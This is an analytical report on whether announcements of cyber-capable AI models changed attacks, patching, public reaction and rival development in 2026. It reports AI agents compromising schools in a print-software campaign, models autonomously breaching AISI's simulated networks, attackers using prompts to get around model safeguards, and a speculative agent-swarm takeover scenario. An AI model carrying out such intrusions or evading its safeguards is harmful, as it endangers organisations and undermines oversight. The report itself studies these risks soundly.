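A rise in scanning in August is also hard to attribute to an AI announcement. Between 28 July and 23 August, scanners posing as AI companies' web crawlers searched GreyNoise's decoys for passwords and keys. Nearly all of this traffic came in August, and it peaked on the last day of the count. OpenAI first warned about Astra on 7 August, but passwords and keys were worth stealing with or without the warning.

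### A study that could detect a reaction

An event study compares what happened after an event with what earlier data would have predicted. Economists use the method to measure how news affects share prices. To apply it to AI announcements, researchers would first need to separate the effect of hearing about a model from the effect of having access to it. The Mythos announcement and OpenAI's August warning were mostly news, while the releases of Opus 4.6 and the downloadable GLM 5.3 gave people new tools. OpenAI's declaration of 1 September is less useful for separating the two effects because the company released the model two days later.

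They would also need a better measure than total sessions. One possibility is the number of separate sources that try to exploit flaws each week. AI should have less effect on attacks such as the decades-old practice of trying default passwords on cameras and routers, so a count of those could serve as a comparison. If A is the number of sources attempting exploits and C the number guessing default passwords, before (0) and after (1) the announcement, the estimated effect is

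(A₁/A₀) / (C₁/C₀) − 1

Suppose the exploit sources rise from 1,000 to 1,300 while the password guessers rise from 1,000 to 1,200. The estimated effect is about 8%, instead of the 30% that a before-and-after comparison would give. The researchers would then repeat the calculation for hundreds of dates without an announcement. If one in ten of those dates showed a rise of 8% or more, the result would be weak evidence that the announcement changed what attackers did.

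New flaws would be the hardest factor to control for, since each one attracts its own attackers. Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked* (2026) reports that notable organisations published around 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. Access to Mythos probably caused some of that increase, and a careless study would attribute the resulting attacks to publicity.

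The scanning that often precedes a disclosure would distort the "before" period too. GreyNoise's *NoiseLetter May 2026* (2026) gives a median of 11 days between the scanning and the disclosure, across 33 flaws. The researchers could avoid most of both problems by counting only attempts on flaws that had been public for at least six months. This count would miss attackers who use AI mainly to exploit new flaws quickly, so the researchers would have to study those attackers separately.

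There may be too few announcements to detect a modest effect. In GreyNoise's weekly totals, the standard deviation is about 21% of the average. If the study's measure varied as much, researchers would need about 18 announcements to have even a 50% chance of detecting a 10% rise. With four announcements, the rise would have to be about 21% for them to have the same chance. A good comparison series would improve these odds by removing changes that affect all attacks at once.

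A short window would also miss anyone who read about Mythos in April and spent the summer building a search system. A longer window would include them, but also everyone who began using AI because the models had become cheaper and better.

The AI companies probably hold more useful data than the owners of decoys. They could count how many accounts ask their models for forbidden help with attacks each day. If that count rose at one company just after a different company's announcement, the rise would be hard to explain by access to a new model, because those customers would still be using the same one. Anthropic's threat report describes individual cases and contains no such daily counts.

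## Did defenders fix more after the announcements?

Defenders' reactions are easier to count than attackers', because software makers publish most of what they fix. But finding a flaw protects users only once the finder reports it, the maintainer writes a patch, and users install it. During 2026 people found flaws much faster than before, and the later steps didn't keep up.

### More flaws found

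The count of about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the previous monthly record, covers only 21 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco, Samsung and Mozilla. Epoch AI left out everyone else to avoid low-quality submissions, so careless filings are unlikely to explain the jump. It thinks models almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but that some of the rise may have come from more people being interested in looking. An announcement can create that interest even among people who never get the model.

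The monthly count of all published flaws rose more gradually. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 5,045 in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig (2026). Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of this year's increase to AI-assisted searching, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

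Some of the increase began before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners could have reacted to Mythos. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reports that in February Claude Opus 4.6, a model anyone could pay to use, had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries. *Established enterprise patching models dead in the water, says report* (Scroxton, 2026) describes research by the patching company Action1 in which both discovery and exploitation of flaws were surging before Mythos. Comparing the months before and after 7 April therefore overstates the announcement's effect.

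### The queue at open-source projects

The most detailed record of what happens after discovery is the public dashboard on which Anthropic (2026) tracks flaws that its models find in open-source software. An early snapshot survives in a post to a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), which makes it possible to compare two dates:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
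| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reports still unpatched in November would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller because some reports are false alarms and maintainers will choose not to fix some real bugs. Maintainers released about the same number of fixes per day before and after early September, so the growing backlog doesn't seem to have made them any faster.

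Reports also wait in a queue before they reach maintainers. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 findings had reached maintainers through that review. Up to about 4,100 confirmed flaws may have been waiting, though some were duplicates or already known. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

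### 217 fixes or 629?

The security researcher Patrick Garrity gave a much lower figure in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). He counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, the list of individual findings that accompanies the dashboard. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed.

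Both 217 and 629 are Anthropic's own numbers. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have since released a fix, while 217 includes only ledger entries marked "fixed". The ledger is probably out of date. Garrity himself found 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, and a CVE is usually published with a fix or after one, so 217 is almost certainly too low.

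The same problem affects Garrity's most striking comparison, that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between September and November but recorded only 15 more fixes. Over roughly the same period, the dashboard's figure rose by 208, from 421 to 629. That increase is about fourteen times the 15 that Garrity cites, though still small beside 12,000.

Garrity also took the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) offers better evidence for his point. It identifies 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. So slow reporting does waste some effort, though probably much less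 than he inferred from the duplicates.

Anthropic had not answered a request for comment on Garrity's review by 11 November, according to Poireault, but it agrees with him about the main problem. A month earlier, the company wrote in *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was still "bottlenecked" on the people who check findings. Neither VulnCheck nor Anthropic is a neutral judge of how well the programme is going, because VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, as KIberblick notes, and Anthropic sells the models that find them.

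### Who does the checking?

Anthropic responded to the bottleneck by letting open-source projects sign up for a free scanner that sends them unreviewed findings. Maintainers now get reports sooner, but they have to check them themselves.

In May, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data transfer tool curl, described spending hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and ending up with one minor vulnerability. VulnCheck says that of 34 published autumn reports from Anthropic, the curl project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and was still assessing nine.

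VulnCheck thinks this casts doubt on Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of its reviewed findings are real. This is weak evidence against that figure because the figure covers only findings that an outside firm has checked, while the scanner sends unchecked ones. The figure also counts bugs that a maintainer would never bother to fix. Even if it is accurate, a maintainer can infer very little from it about how useful the next report will be.

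Severity ratings from Anthropic's Claude don't help much either when a volunteer with little time has to choose which report to read first. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%.

Publicity may be making this worse. If news about AI leads thousands of people to search popular code for flaws with a model, maintainers receive many more reports, including bad ones, and have less time for the serious ones. On 26 October the curl project stopped accepting private reports of low- and medium-severity flaws, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. But the problem started well before Mythos, and its maintainers were already complaining about worthless AI-written reports in 2025.

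Verifying findings before reporting them seems to help get them fixed. KIberblick's publisher, which runs a small AI-assisted search, verified each of 120 findings before reporting them to 15 projects. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of them. For Anthropic's reports, the share is 12%. The two programmes aren't closely comparable, since 120 reports put little strain on maintainers and many of Anthropic's reports are recent. Still, a maintainer who receives a few well-documented reports will probably fix a larger share of them than one who receives hundreds of doubtful ones.

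### Fixes at companies that own their code

The large software companies did much better. In April, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with 271 fixes for flaws that Mythos Preview had found, according to the technology site devtake. That is nearly three times as many fixes as all the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard combined had released by 22 May.

Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October, more than it had ever fixed in a whole year, and another 1,093 in November (Selden 2026, *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem*). Anthropic reported in May that a Palo Alto Networks release included over five times as many patches as usual and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic chose those examples, so they probably aren't typical of its partners.

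These companies have paid security staff, a way to test each change, and an established way to deliver updates. None of this helps volunteers who maintain software libraries. Anthropic's dashboard understates what its restricted programme achieved because it leaves out the flaws that partners find and fix in their own products.

Fix counts can exaggerate progress too. Selden points out that AI is speeding up coding as well as the search for flaws, so some of the new fixes may be for mistakes people recently made with AI's help. A company that fixes twice as many flaws but also introduces twice as many isn't getting safer. But the flaws that Anthropic publicized in April were 16 to 27 years old, which suggests that AI is at least partly clearing a backlog of old flaws.

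### Installing the patches

Firefox normally updates itself, so most of Mozilla's fixes probably reached users within days. Companies take longer to patch their servers. The credit-rating agency Moody's found a median of 87 days after disclosure for flaws that attackers were known to be using and 107 days for other flaws, as reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

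Moody's published its patching figures in October, but the data are from February and cover the previous two years. They describe how organisations patched before the Mythos announcement, so they can't show whether it changed anything.

These figures give some idea of how strongly administrators respond to bad news. Knowing that attackers are already using a flaw is a much better reason to hurry than a general statement about AI, yet the median patching time for those flaws was only 19% shorter than for others. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a vague announcement that doubled the speed of attackers had to shorten patching time by about 19% to leave defenders no worse off. A press release about a model would therefore need to speed up patching about as much as evidence of real attacks does. This comparison is rough because exploited flaws differ from others in other ways too.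 If they are harder to patch, for example, the news may have had more effect than the medians suggest.

More recent data look worse at first sight. The security company Detectify examined the internet-facing systems of 1,293 customers. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open, depending on the region, were more than 90 days old.

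Snapshots like this make patching look slower than it is, because old flaws accumulate. Suppose a company discovers 100 flaws a month, fixes 90 within a week and leaves the other 10 open for two years. On a typical day, it has about 21 open flaws that it will fix within a week of discovery and 240 that it will leave for two years. Of those 240, 210 are over 90 days old. So about 80% of its open flaws are over 90 days old, even though it fixes 90% of the flaws it discovers within a week.

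Detectify also measured the share of serious flaws that customers fixed within 90 days of detection, which avoids this problem:

| Sector | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|
| Consumer goods and brands | 46.2% |
| Technology | 37.4% |
| Finance and banking | 30.6% |
| Manufacturing | 23.9% |
| Public bodies | 8.3% |

If each sector kept fixing flaws at a constant rate, a flaw would stay open for an average of about five months at the consumer brands and almost three years at public bodies. All of these organisations were paying for a scanner that told them about the flaws. Detectify's chief executive blamed the public bodies' delays on old equipment, slow purchasing and systems that are hard to take offline. More publicity wouldn't remove these obstacles directly, but it might help security teams get money to remove them.

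Large companies don't necessarily patch well either. In a survey of 1,300 security leaders by Chainguard, which sells ready-patched software, 66% of those at companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation at least sometimes knowingly left serious flaws unpatched. The figure was 27% at companies with under $250 million, according to *66% of billion-dollar companies knowingly leave critical vulnerabilities unpatched* (The IT Nerd, 2026). Some of the gap probably arises because small companies that never scan their systems can't knowingly leave flaws unpatched. Large companies mostly blamed disruption and competing business priorities, while small ones struggled to test patches before installing them.

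### Why some organisations stay behind

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) call the slow group "trailing-edge organisations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

They argue that this neglect may have been fairly rational. Breaking into a company used to take skilled people, and there were far fewer of them than vulnerable companies, so a small firm with little worth stealing could expect attackers to leave it alone. Many firms began spending on security only after an attack.

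AI changes that calculation by making attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack takes $5,000 of skilled labour and succeeds one time in ten. It makes money only if a successful break-in is worth more than $50,000. If AI lowers the cost to $50, the break-in only has to be worth more than $500. The PaperCut campaign, in which AI agents compromised hundreds of schools and offices that use the same print software, looks like an early case of this.

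Murphy and Stone also question a more hopeful argument about software security, which they trace to Garfinkel and Dafoe. A program contains a finite number of flaws. When both sides spend little, an attacker can usually find one the defender has missed, but a defender who spends enough can eventually find nearly all of them. Mozilla and Microsoft might conceivably manage this. The argument doesn't apply to an organisation that won't or can't invest, and every flaw Microsoft fixes becomes public knowledge that attackers can use against customers who haven't installed the fix.

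An estimated 100,000 medical providers keep patient records in OpenEMR, which is free software. VulnCheck published a large batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November 2026 and another five days later. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attacks on VulnCheck's decoys began within 24 hours of the first batch. Over the next 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 addresses, and some of the attackers stole database passwords and installed back doors. A small clinic is unlikely to update its records system within a day. The attackers used only six of the more than 100 flaws published that month, plus two from earlier in the year, and decoys can't show how many real clinics the attackers hit.

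### Twice as many exploited flaws

By the afternoon of 13 November, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck says the share of CVEs that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total is a doubled number of exploited flaws:

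- 2025: 48,150 × 0.014 ≈ 670, or about 13 a week
- 2026 to 13 November: 100,222 × 0.014 ≈ 1,400, or about 31 a week

If none of the additional flaws had interested attackers, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. The actual share could still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that came out in the autumn.

The figure of 1,400 is an estimate. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several lists of exploited flaws, warns against dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number published. The published total has grown partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. In the first eight months of 2026, Zero Day Clock counted 57,883 published flaws and 674 newly listed as exploited. A rate of 1.4% would have given 810.

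Google's stricter count shows a smaller increase. Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of the year and 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose by about two-thirds. It attributed this mainly to attackers quickly building exploits for flaws that were already public, often with a patch available, rather than to a large number of zero-days. If so, installing patches faster would prevent more of the new attacks than finding further flaws would.

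Attackers seem slightly less drawn to flaws that AI finds than to the average flaw. In July, VulnCheck estimated that attackers had exploited about 1% of AI-discovered flaws, according to *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). By November, they had exploited only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. At the usual rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would be around 5%. Some of the difference may be because many of the 442 are recent.

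More exploited flaws don't necessarily mean more victims. One flaw in a popular firewall can do more harm than fifty in obscure web plug-ins, and spies might otherwise have spent years secretly using some of the flaws that attackers used openly in 2026. But the increase does mean more urgent work for administrators. In *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*, Zorz (2026) reports on another survey, of 214 experts, which found that nearly half of large firms closed or shelved findings they hadn't confirmed.

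### Which gains needed publicity?

Better models, restricted access and the announcement all arrived in the same spring, but they would have helped different people. Mozilla's 271 fixes are the clearest example of a gain that didn't need publicity. Mozilla had the findings, and its engineers fixed the flaws. The release came out within weeks of the announcement, so much of the work had probably started before it. Most fixes at Anthropic's other partners didn't need publicity either, nor did fixes for flaws Anthropic reported privately to open-source projects.

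The timing of the June jump also suggests that early access mattered. An outsider who started looking for flaws because of the news on 7 April had at most twelve weeks to set up a search, find a flaw, report it and wait for a fix before the end of June. In 2026, more than a third of the fixes on Project Zero's tracker took vendors more than 60 days. A company searching its own code with Mythos had a head start and could skip the reporting.

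Publicity probably did more for the broader rise. Garrity's 442 CVEs are about 0.5% of the year's total, so most of the new ones came from elsewhere, including many researchers and companies using models already on sale. Some of them presumably started because of the publicity about Mythos. Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* in June that uncritical press coverage had wrongly convinced everyone that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. If he was right, access to Mythos mattered less than people thought, and much of the benefit may have come from persuading defenders to use the models they already had. But those models were getting better and cheaper all year, and nobody has separated that effect from the effect of publicity.

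Epoch AI's 21 organisations could provide a partial test. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had Mythos from the first day, while some of the others apparently didn't. If companies without access also published a much larger number of serious flaws in May and June, restricted access can't fully explain the increase. The comparison would have to stop in June, when Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access.

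Publicity matters most for getting patches installed, because no private programme can reach every clinic and council, but we lack evidence that patching improved after the announcements. The Moody's data are too early to show a change, and Detectify's results cover a single period with no earlier one for comparison. Many organisations act the same day when news reports give a product and a date, as reports on PHP2Shell did. An announcement about a model gives neither, so an administrator who takes it seriously still has to decide what to do.

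Examples of organisations that changed their plans because of an announcement are hard to find. According to the security site Anti-Abuse, Oracle moved to monthly patches after many years of releasing its main security updates quarterly. But Anthropic named Oracle among the companies that were finding and fixing flaws faster, so Oracle may have changed its schedule because it had more fixes to release, regardless of the publicity.

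In Chainguard's survey, 91% of security leaders said that AI-accelerated attacks had changed their jobs more than anything else in the past decade. The survey's summary mentions increased security spending but doesn't connect it to Mythos or any other announcement. People worried about AI may well ask for bigger budgets, but to show that an announcement helped them get the money, a survey would have to ask when the budget changed and what the board had been told.

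## How do the public, markets and officials react?

Most people who heard about Mythos had no systems to patch, and many of them got the news from general columnists. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* recounts how Thomas Friedman interrupted his *New York Times* coverage of the war with Iran to call Anthropic's decision not to release the model a "terrifying warning sign". Friedman warned that a widely available Mythos would let any criminal or small country hack major infrastructure. Anthropic's own system card was less alarming, since the model had failed to finish a simulated attack on industrial control systems. Such fear could make readers slightly safer if it led them to turn on automatic updates, but Friedman's column was about geopolitics.

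### Official warnings

Officials began addressing people outside the security industry that spring. The UK government wrote to businesses after AISI tested Mythos, and a security adviser quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability* called its message "an alarm bell". *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence*, from New Zealand's cyber agency, the NCSC, gave company leaders a list of questions to ask their staff and suggested that software developers consider using such models to review their code before each update. Another of the agency's pages, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, repeated as fact that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws. That figure came from Anthropic, so the page is not independent evidence for it.

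Bank regulators met to discuss Mythos after the April announcement, and by September the chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system for the G20, had also expressed concern. The meetings protect bank customers only if they lead to orders or bigger budgets. Banking is unusual because regulators can order banks to act, for example by replacing old equipment by a certain date. Swire thought publicity helps most where nobody can give such orders. Regulators could also have learned about Mythos privately and given the same orders, so the public announcement probably mattered less to banks than to businesses that nobody supervises.

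The broadest warning came on 22 June from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. Six heads of cyber agencies signed NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They wrote of AI's effect on attack and defence that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked company boards to connect fewer systems to the outside world, patch faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten control over who can log in, and rehearse for a break-in. They conceded that none of this advice was new. They named no model, product or flaw, so boards still had to work out where to start.

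Software makers issued patches at record rates over the following months, while officials saw no comparable rise in attacks, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). The statement probably didn't prompt the patches. The jump in published flaws that Epoch AI recorded had already appeared in June, and a company can't find, fix and release hundreds of patches in the eight days that remained in the month.

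### What Britain's cyber agency asked for in December

On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day with a post by Peter Haigh, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. It is a good deal more specific than the Five Eyes statement. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sets out its three priorities, in order:

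1. Internet-facing systems. Disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online, and put many of the remaining systems behind a login or a company's private network. Patch these systems "within hours (rather than days)" and watch them continuously for signs of a break-in.
2. Old systems. If nobody can scan, patch or monitor an internet-facing system, plan to replace or remove it. Until then, assume that an attacker may already be inside.
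3. Everything else. Use passkeys, which replace passwords, or at least require a second proof of identity. Test backups, rehearse for incidents and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC also told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

Organisations typically take about three months to patch even flaws that attackers are already using, so patching within hours is a lot to ask. Disconnecting systems is more realistic, which is a good reason to put it first. Suppose a company takes 90 days to patch 40 internet-facing servers, so each new flaw exposes it for 3,600 server-days. Taking 30 of them off the internet cuts the total to 900. To get the same reduction from faster patching, the company would have to patch all 40 in about three weeks. The 30 servers also stay out of attackers' direct reach when the next flaw appears.

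The agency thought the latest models could possibly, "perhaps likely", break into some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It did not claim the test had proved that AI can reliably break into well-defended organisations. It expected that defenders could detect such attacks, but this helps only organisations that monitor their networks.

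According to the post, open-weight models trail the best ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach comparable ability during 2027. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra in early September, that lag would end between January and March. A hospital that needs a year to replace an old system would still be using it then.

The government has the same trouble with its own computers. In July The Record, a security news site, covered Cyber Shield, an NCSC plan that includes AI agents to repair weaknesses automatically. A specialist quoted by SecurityBrief UK asked how that could work on networks "that can't run a basic patch cycle", and cited an official audit that classed nearly a third of government IT as outdated. Officials have at least tried the models on their own code, as the government's case study *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes. In November, though, MPs still thought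 the country was unprepared, and a House of Lords committee had criticized the government's preparations (Kelly, 2026, *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance*).

### Share prices and an open letter

Shares in security companies fell in March, after the leak that revealed Mythos. The leak is unusually informative because it gave nobody access to the model, so any reaction was to the news alone. The fall is a little surprising, because investors who mainly expected more attacks might also have expected companies to buy more protection. Perhaps they thought AI would do the security firms' work more cheaply, or perhaps some of them were selling technology shares for unrelated reasons. A share price reflects investors' guesses about a company's profits, so the fall doesn't show whether they expected attackers or defenders to benefit more.

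On 27 August, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were among more than 100 signatories of an open letter warning of a "limited window" for strengthening defences, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. The letter is somewhat more believable than a launch announcement because rival companies signed it, so it wasn't promoting any one company's product. But some signatories were also deciding, through their own releases, how long the window would last. OpenAI declared Astra Critical five days after the letter and released it two days later.

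### Fake Mythos websites

Fraudsters didn't need the model to profit from its name. The security company BforeAI counted 3,188 web domains exploiting the Claude and Mythos names in what it describes as the six weeks after the announcement. BforeAI sells protection against such sites, and its count is much broader than it sounds. BforeAI's *Anthropic Mythos Phishing Domains* (2026) sorts the domains by the words in their names:

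| Words in the domain name | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| "claude" only | 2,300 |
| "mythos" only | 500 |
| Both | 96 |

The groups add up to about 2,900, which leaves almost 300 unexplained. More than 70% of the total had "claude" but not "mythos" in the name. Claude had been a popular product for years and is also a common first name. "Mythos" is an ordinary Greek word, and some of the matches were gambling sites. One site in the collection presents itself as an archive of complaints about Anthropic banning its users. BforeAI concedes that some of the security-themed sites could be genuine.

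The count also began on 1 April, six days before the announcement, and BforeAI gives no figure for an earlier period. A better measure would be the number of new "mythos" domains registered each day before and after 7 April, excluding those of businesses unrelated to AI. That number probably jumped, since few people would have registered a name like "claudemythospreview" before hearing of Claude Mythos Preview.

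Some of the sites BforeAI describes would be dangerous to companies curious about Mythos. One posed as "Mythos by Anthropic" and invited visitors to request access. Others offered to scan a company's software for flaws, which could lead staff to hand over private code, login keys or a list of known weaknesses. Restricting the real model probably made this fraud easier, because anyone can check whether a product is on general sale, but people expect an invitation to a secretive preview to look unfamiliar. BforeAI doesn't report how many people fell for the fraud, so the harm could be anywhere from trivial to serious.

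### Was the danger exaggerated?

In April, Sam Altman called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". He was criticizing how the model was presented, so testing the model can't show whether he was right. On 7 August, his own company warned that Astra might reach the top level of the company's cyber risk scale. He may still have been right about Mythos, since both companies could have been describing real abilities in a way that helped sales.

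Newport made the more testable claim that Mythos was only a modest improvement. He pointed out that people had worried about AI hacking for years, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had already found over 500 previously unknown flaws. On the benchmark where models reproduce old flaws, Mythos scored 83.1% against 66.6% for Opus, which Newport called "solid incremental progress". He also cited critics who objected that the Firefox test ran with normal protections switched off, and others who said small models could find the same flaws.

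He was right that the ability had been growing for some time. But a modest gain on one task can produce a large gain in complete attacks, because an attack has many steps and usually fails if any of them does. If each of ten steps worked 66.6% of the time, the whole attack would succeed 1.7% of the time. At 83.1%, it would succeed 15.7% of the time, about nine times as often. This is only an illustration, since the benchmark doesn't measure the steps of an attack, but the Firefox results also showed a large gain, from two working exploits to 181. The missing protections made the Firefox test unrealistic, but they made it easier for both models.

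The evidence from small models is also weaker than Newport made it look. He cited the head of the AI company Hugging Face and Stanislav Fort as separate confirmations, but a reader commented that both were describing Fort's experiment. In that experiment, Fort had shown the models which function to examine.

AISI has no model to sell, so its tests are the best evidence against the doubters. In April Mythos became the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended network. Two OpenAI models have since solved Zero Energy, a simulation with better defenses. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that the models invented and tested their own methods of attack, something AISI had not seen in its simulations before. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

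Even so, some headlines overstated the result. GPT-6.2 Astra's solution in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for $50, was its best of twelve. Its median was 15.4 hours and $168, according to Constantin. The older GPT-6 Astra had a median of 42.6 hours and $429. Some reports also contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network, which is a different task from solving it.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence about that one network. If the model's true success rate there were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because all twelve attacks were on the same one. AISI also accidentally gave the models extra access to internal systems when setting up the test, so they effectively started with a foothold. The test therefore shows more about how well they spread through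 a network than about how well they break into one. AISI plans to test attacks with and without a foothold separately next time. The network had automatic defences but no staff to notice an intruder.

The independent tests support Anthropic's claim of a real advance in April better than they support Newport's doubts, but they don't support every prediction people have since attached to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might create a network of hijacked machines capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, survive on the machines or escape the police (quoted in Johnson 2026, *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*). Martin seems right that the prediction depends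 on those steps. Zero Energy doesn't provide evidence for them, because AISI's models had no internet access and attacked a single network that nobody was defending.

### Do repeated warnings wear out attention?

British organisations received at least five official warnings about AI and cyberattacks in eight months: the letter in the spring, the Five Eyes statement in June, and messages from NCSC officials in September, November and December. In November, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*). Experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws at a rate that matched the surge in discoveries. VulnCheck's figures suggest that the number of flaws under attack roughly doubled during 2026, but a manager whose own network saw no incidents would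 not have noticed.

A sensible person can lose confidence in such warnings without being lazy. Suppose a council's IT manager starts out 80% confident that the people issuing them are good forecasters. The manager expects a good forecaster's warning to precede a noticeable attack half the time, and a bad forecaster's only 10% of the time. After k warnings with no noticeable attack, the manager's confidence is

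0.8 × 0.5^k / (0.8 × 0.5^k + 0.2 × 0.9^k)

It falls to 69% after one warning with no visible attack, and to 28% after four, when the fifth arrives. The numbers are invented, and the manager's reasoning has a weakness, because a sound warning can look like a false alarm. The manager may see no attack because the council acted on the warning, because the intruders are hidden, or because the danger is still a few months off.

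Newport wants people to discount AI companies' claims "almost entirely" until somebody verifies them. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne complained to Johnson that people were using cybersecurity as "an excuse for these AI doomer arguments" when businesses should be strengthening their systems. A manager who has stopped believing the companies may also ignore the NCSC, even though it gives better reasons. Perhaps for that reason, some officials have tried a calmer tone. The NCSC's Chichester, quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, said that "attackers aren't omnipotent" and encouraged defenders to use the models themselves.

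Organisations' actions are better evidence than commentators' opinions, and they suggest that people were still paying attention in October. After half a year of warnings, owners still took hundreds of sites offline within about a day of the PHP2Shell leak. But that news was about a specific product they were running, and a fix was due within hours. The same people may have stopped reading general warnings about AI by then, and their quick response to the PHP leak wouldn't show whether they had.

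## Do public warnings push rival developers to build the same ability?

Competitors have a reason to study an AI company's warnings even when other readers ignore them. A company that shows its model is dangerous almost always suggests that the model is also advanced, and a rival that thinks it is falling behind may speed up its own work. Rivals who read the Mythos post learned that the ability was achievable and that Anthropic already had it, though they got neither the model nor a list of unpatched flaws.

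If warnings push rivals to build the same ability, this could help attackers indirectly. Attackers can steal a model, use prompts to get around its safeguards, or download it if its developer publishes the weights, and each additional developer gives them another chance. Suppose each developer has an independent one-in-ten chance per year of losing control of its model. The chance that at least one does so is 19% with two developers and 47% with six. But more developers also means more tools for defenders, so a race wouldn't necessarily favour attackers.

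### A laboratory, its rival and the defenders

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a laboratory, A, has found verifiable evidence that its AI system is dangerous. A can warn the public or say nothing. If it warns, defenders take precautions, which lower the chance of an accident that would hurt the whole industry. But A's rival, B, also hears the warning and may bring its next big research investment forward, which makes the accident more likely.

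Rival B can trust developer A's evidence of danger but doesn't know how much progress A has made. A may be advanced, meaning it has a valuable lead that B could still close. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so A's warning is some evidence that A is advanced.

A's decision depends on four quantities:

- b is what A gains by warning, both from the lower accident risk and from any outside reward, such as a subsidy or good publicity.
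- k is what the warning costs A, for example in checking the evidence and removing sensitive details. It varies from case to case.
- K is what A loses if B speeds up. An advanced laboratory loses more (K_H) than a less advanced one (K_L), because it has a lead to protect.
- x is the chance that B speeds up after a warning.

A warns if k < b − Kx. Advanced laboratories have a larger K than other laboratories, so they stay silent more often given the same evidence of danger.

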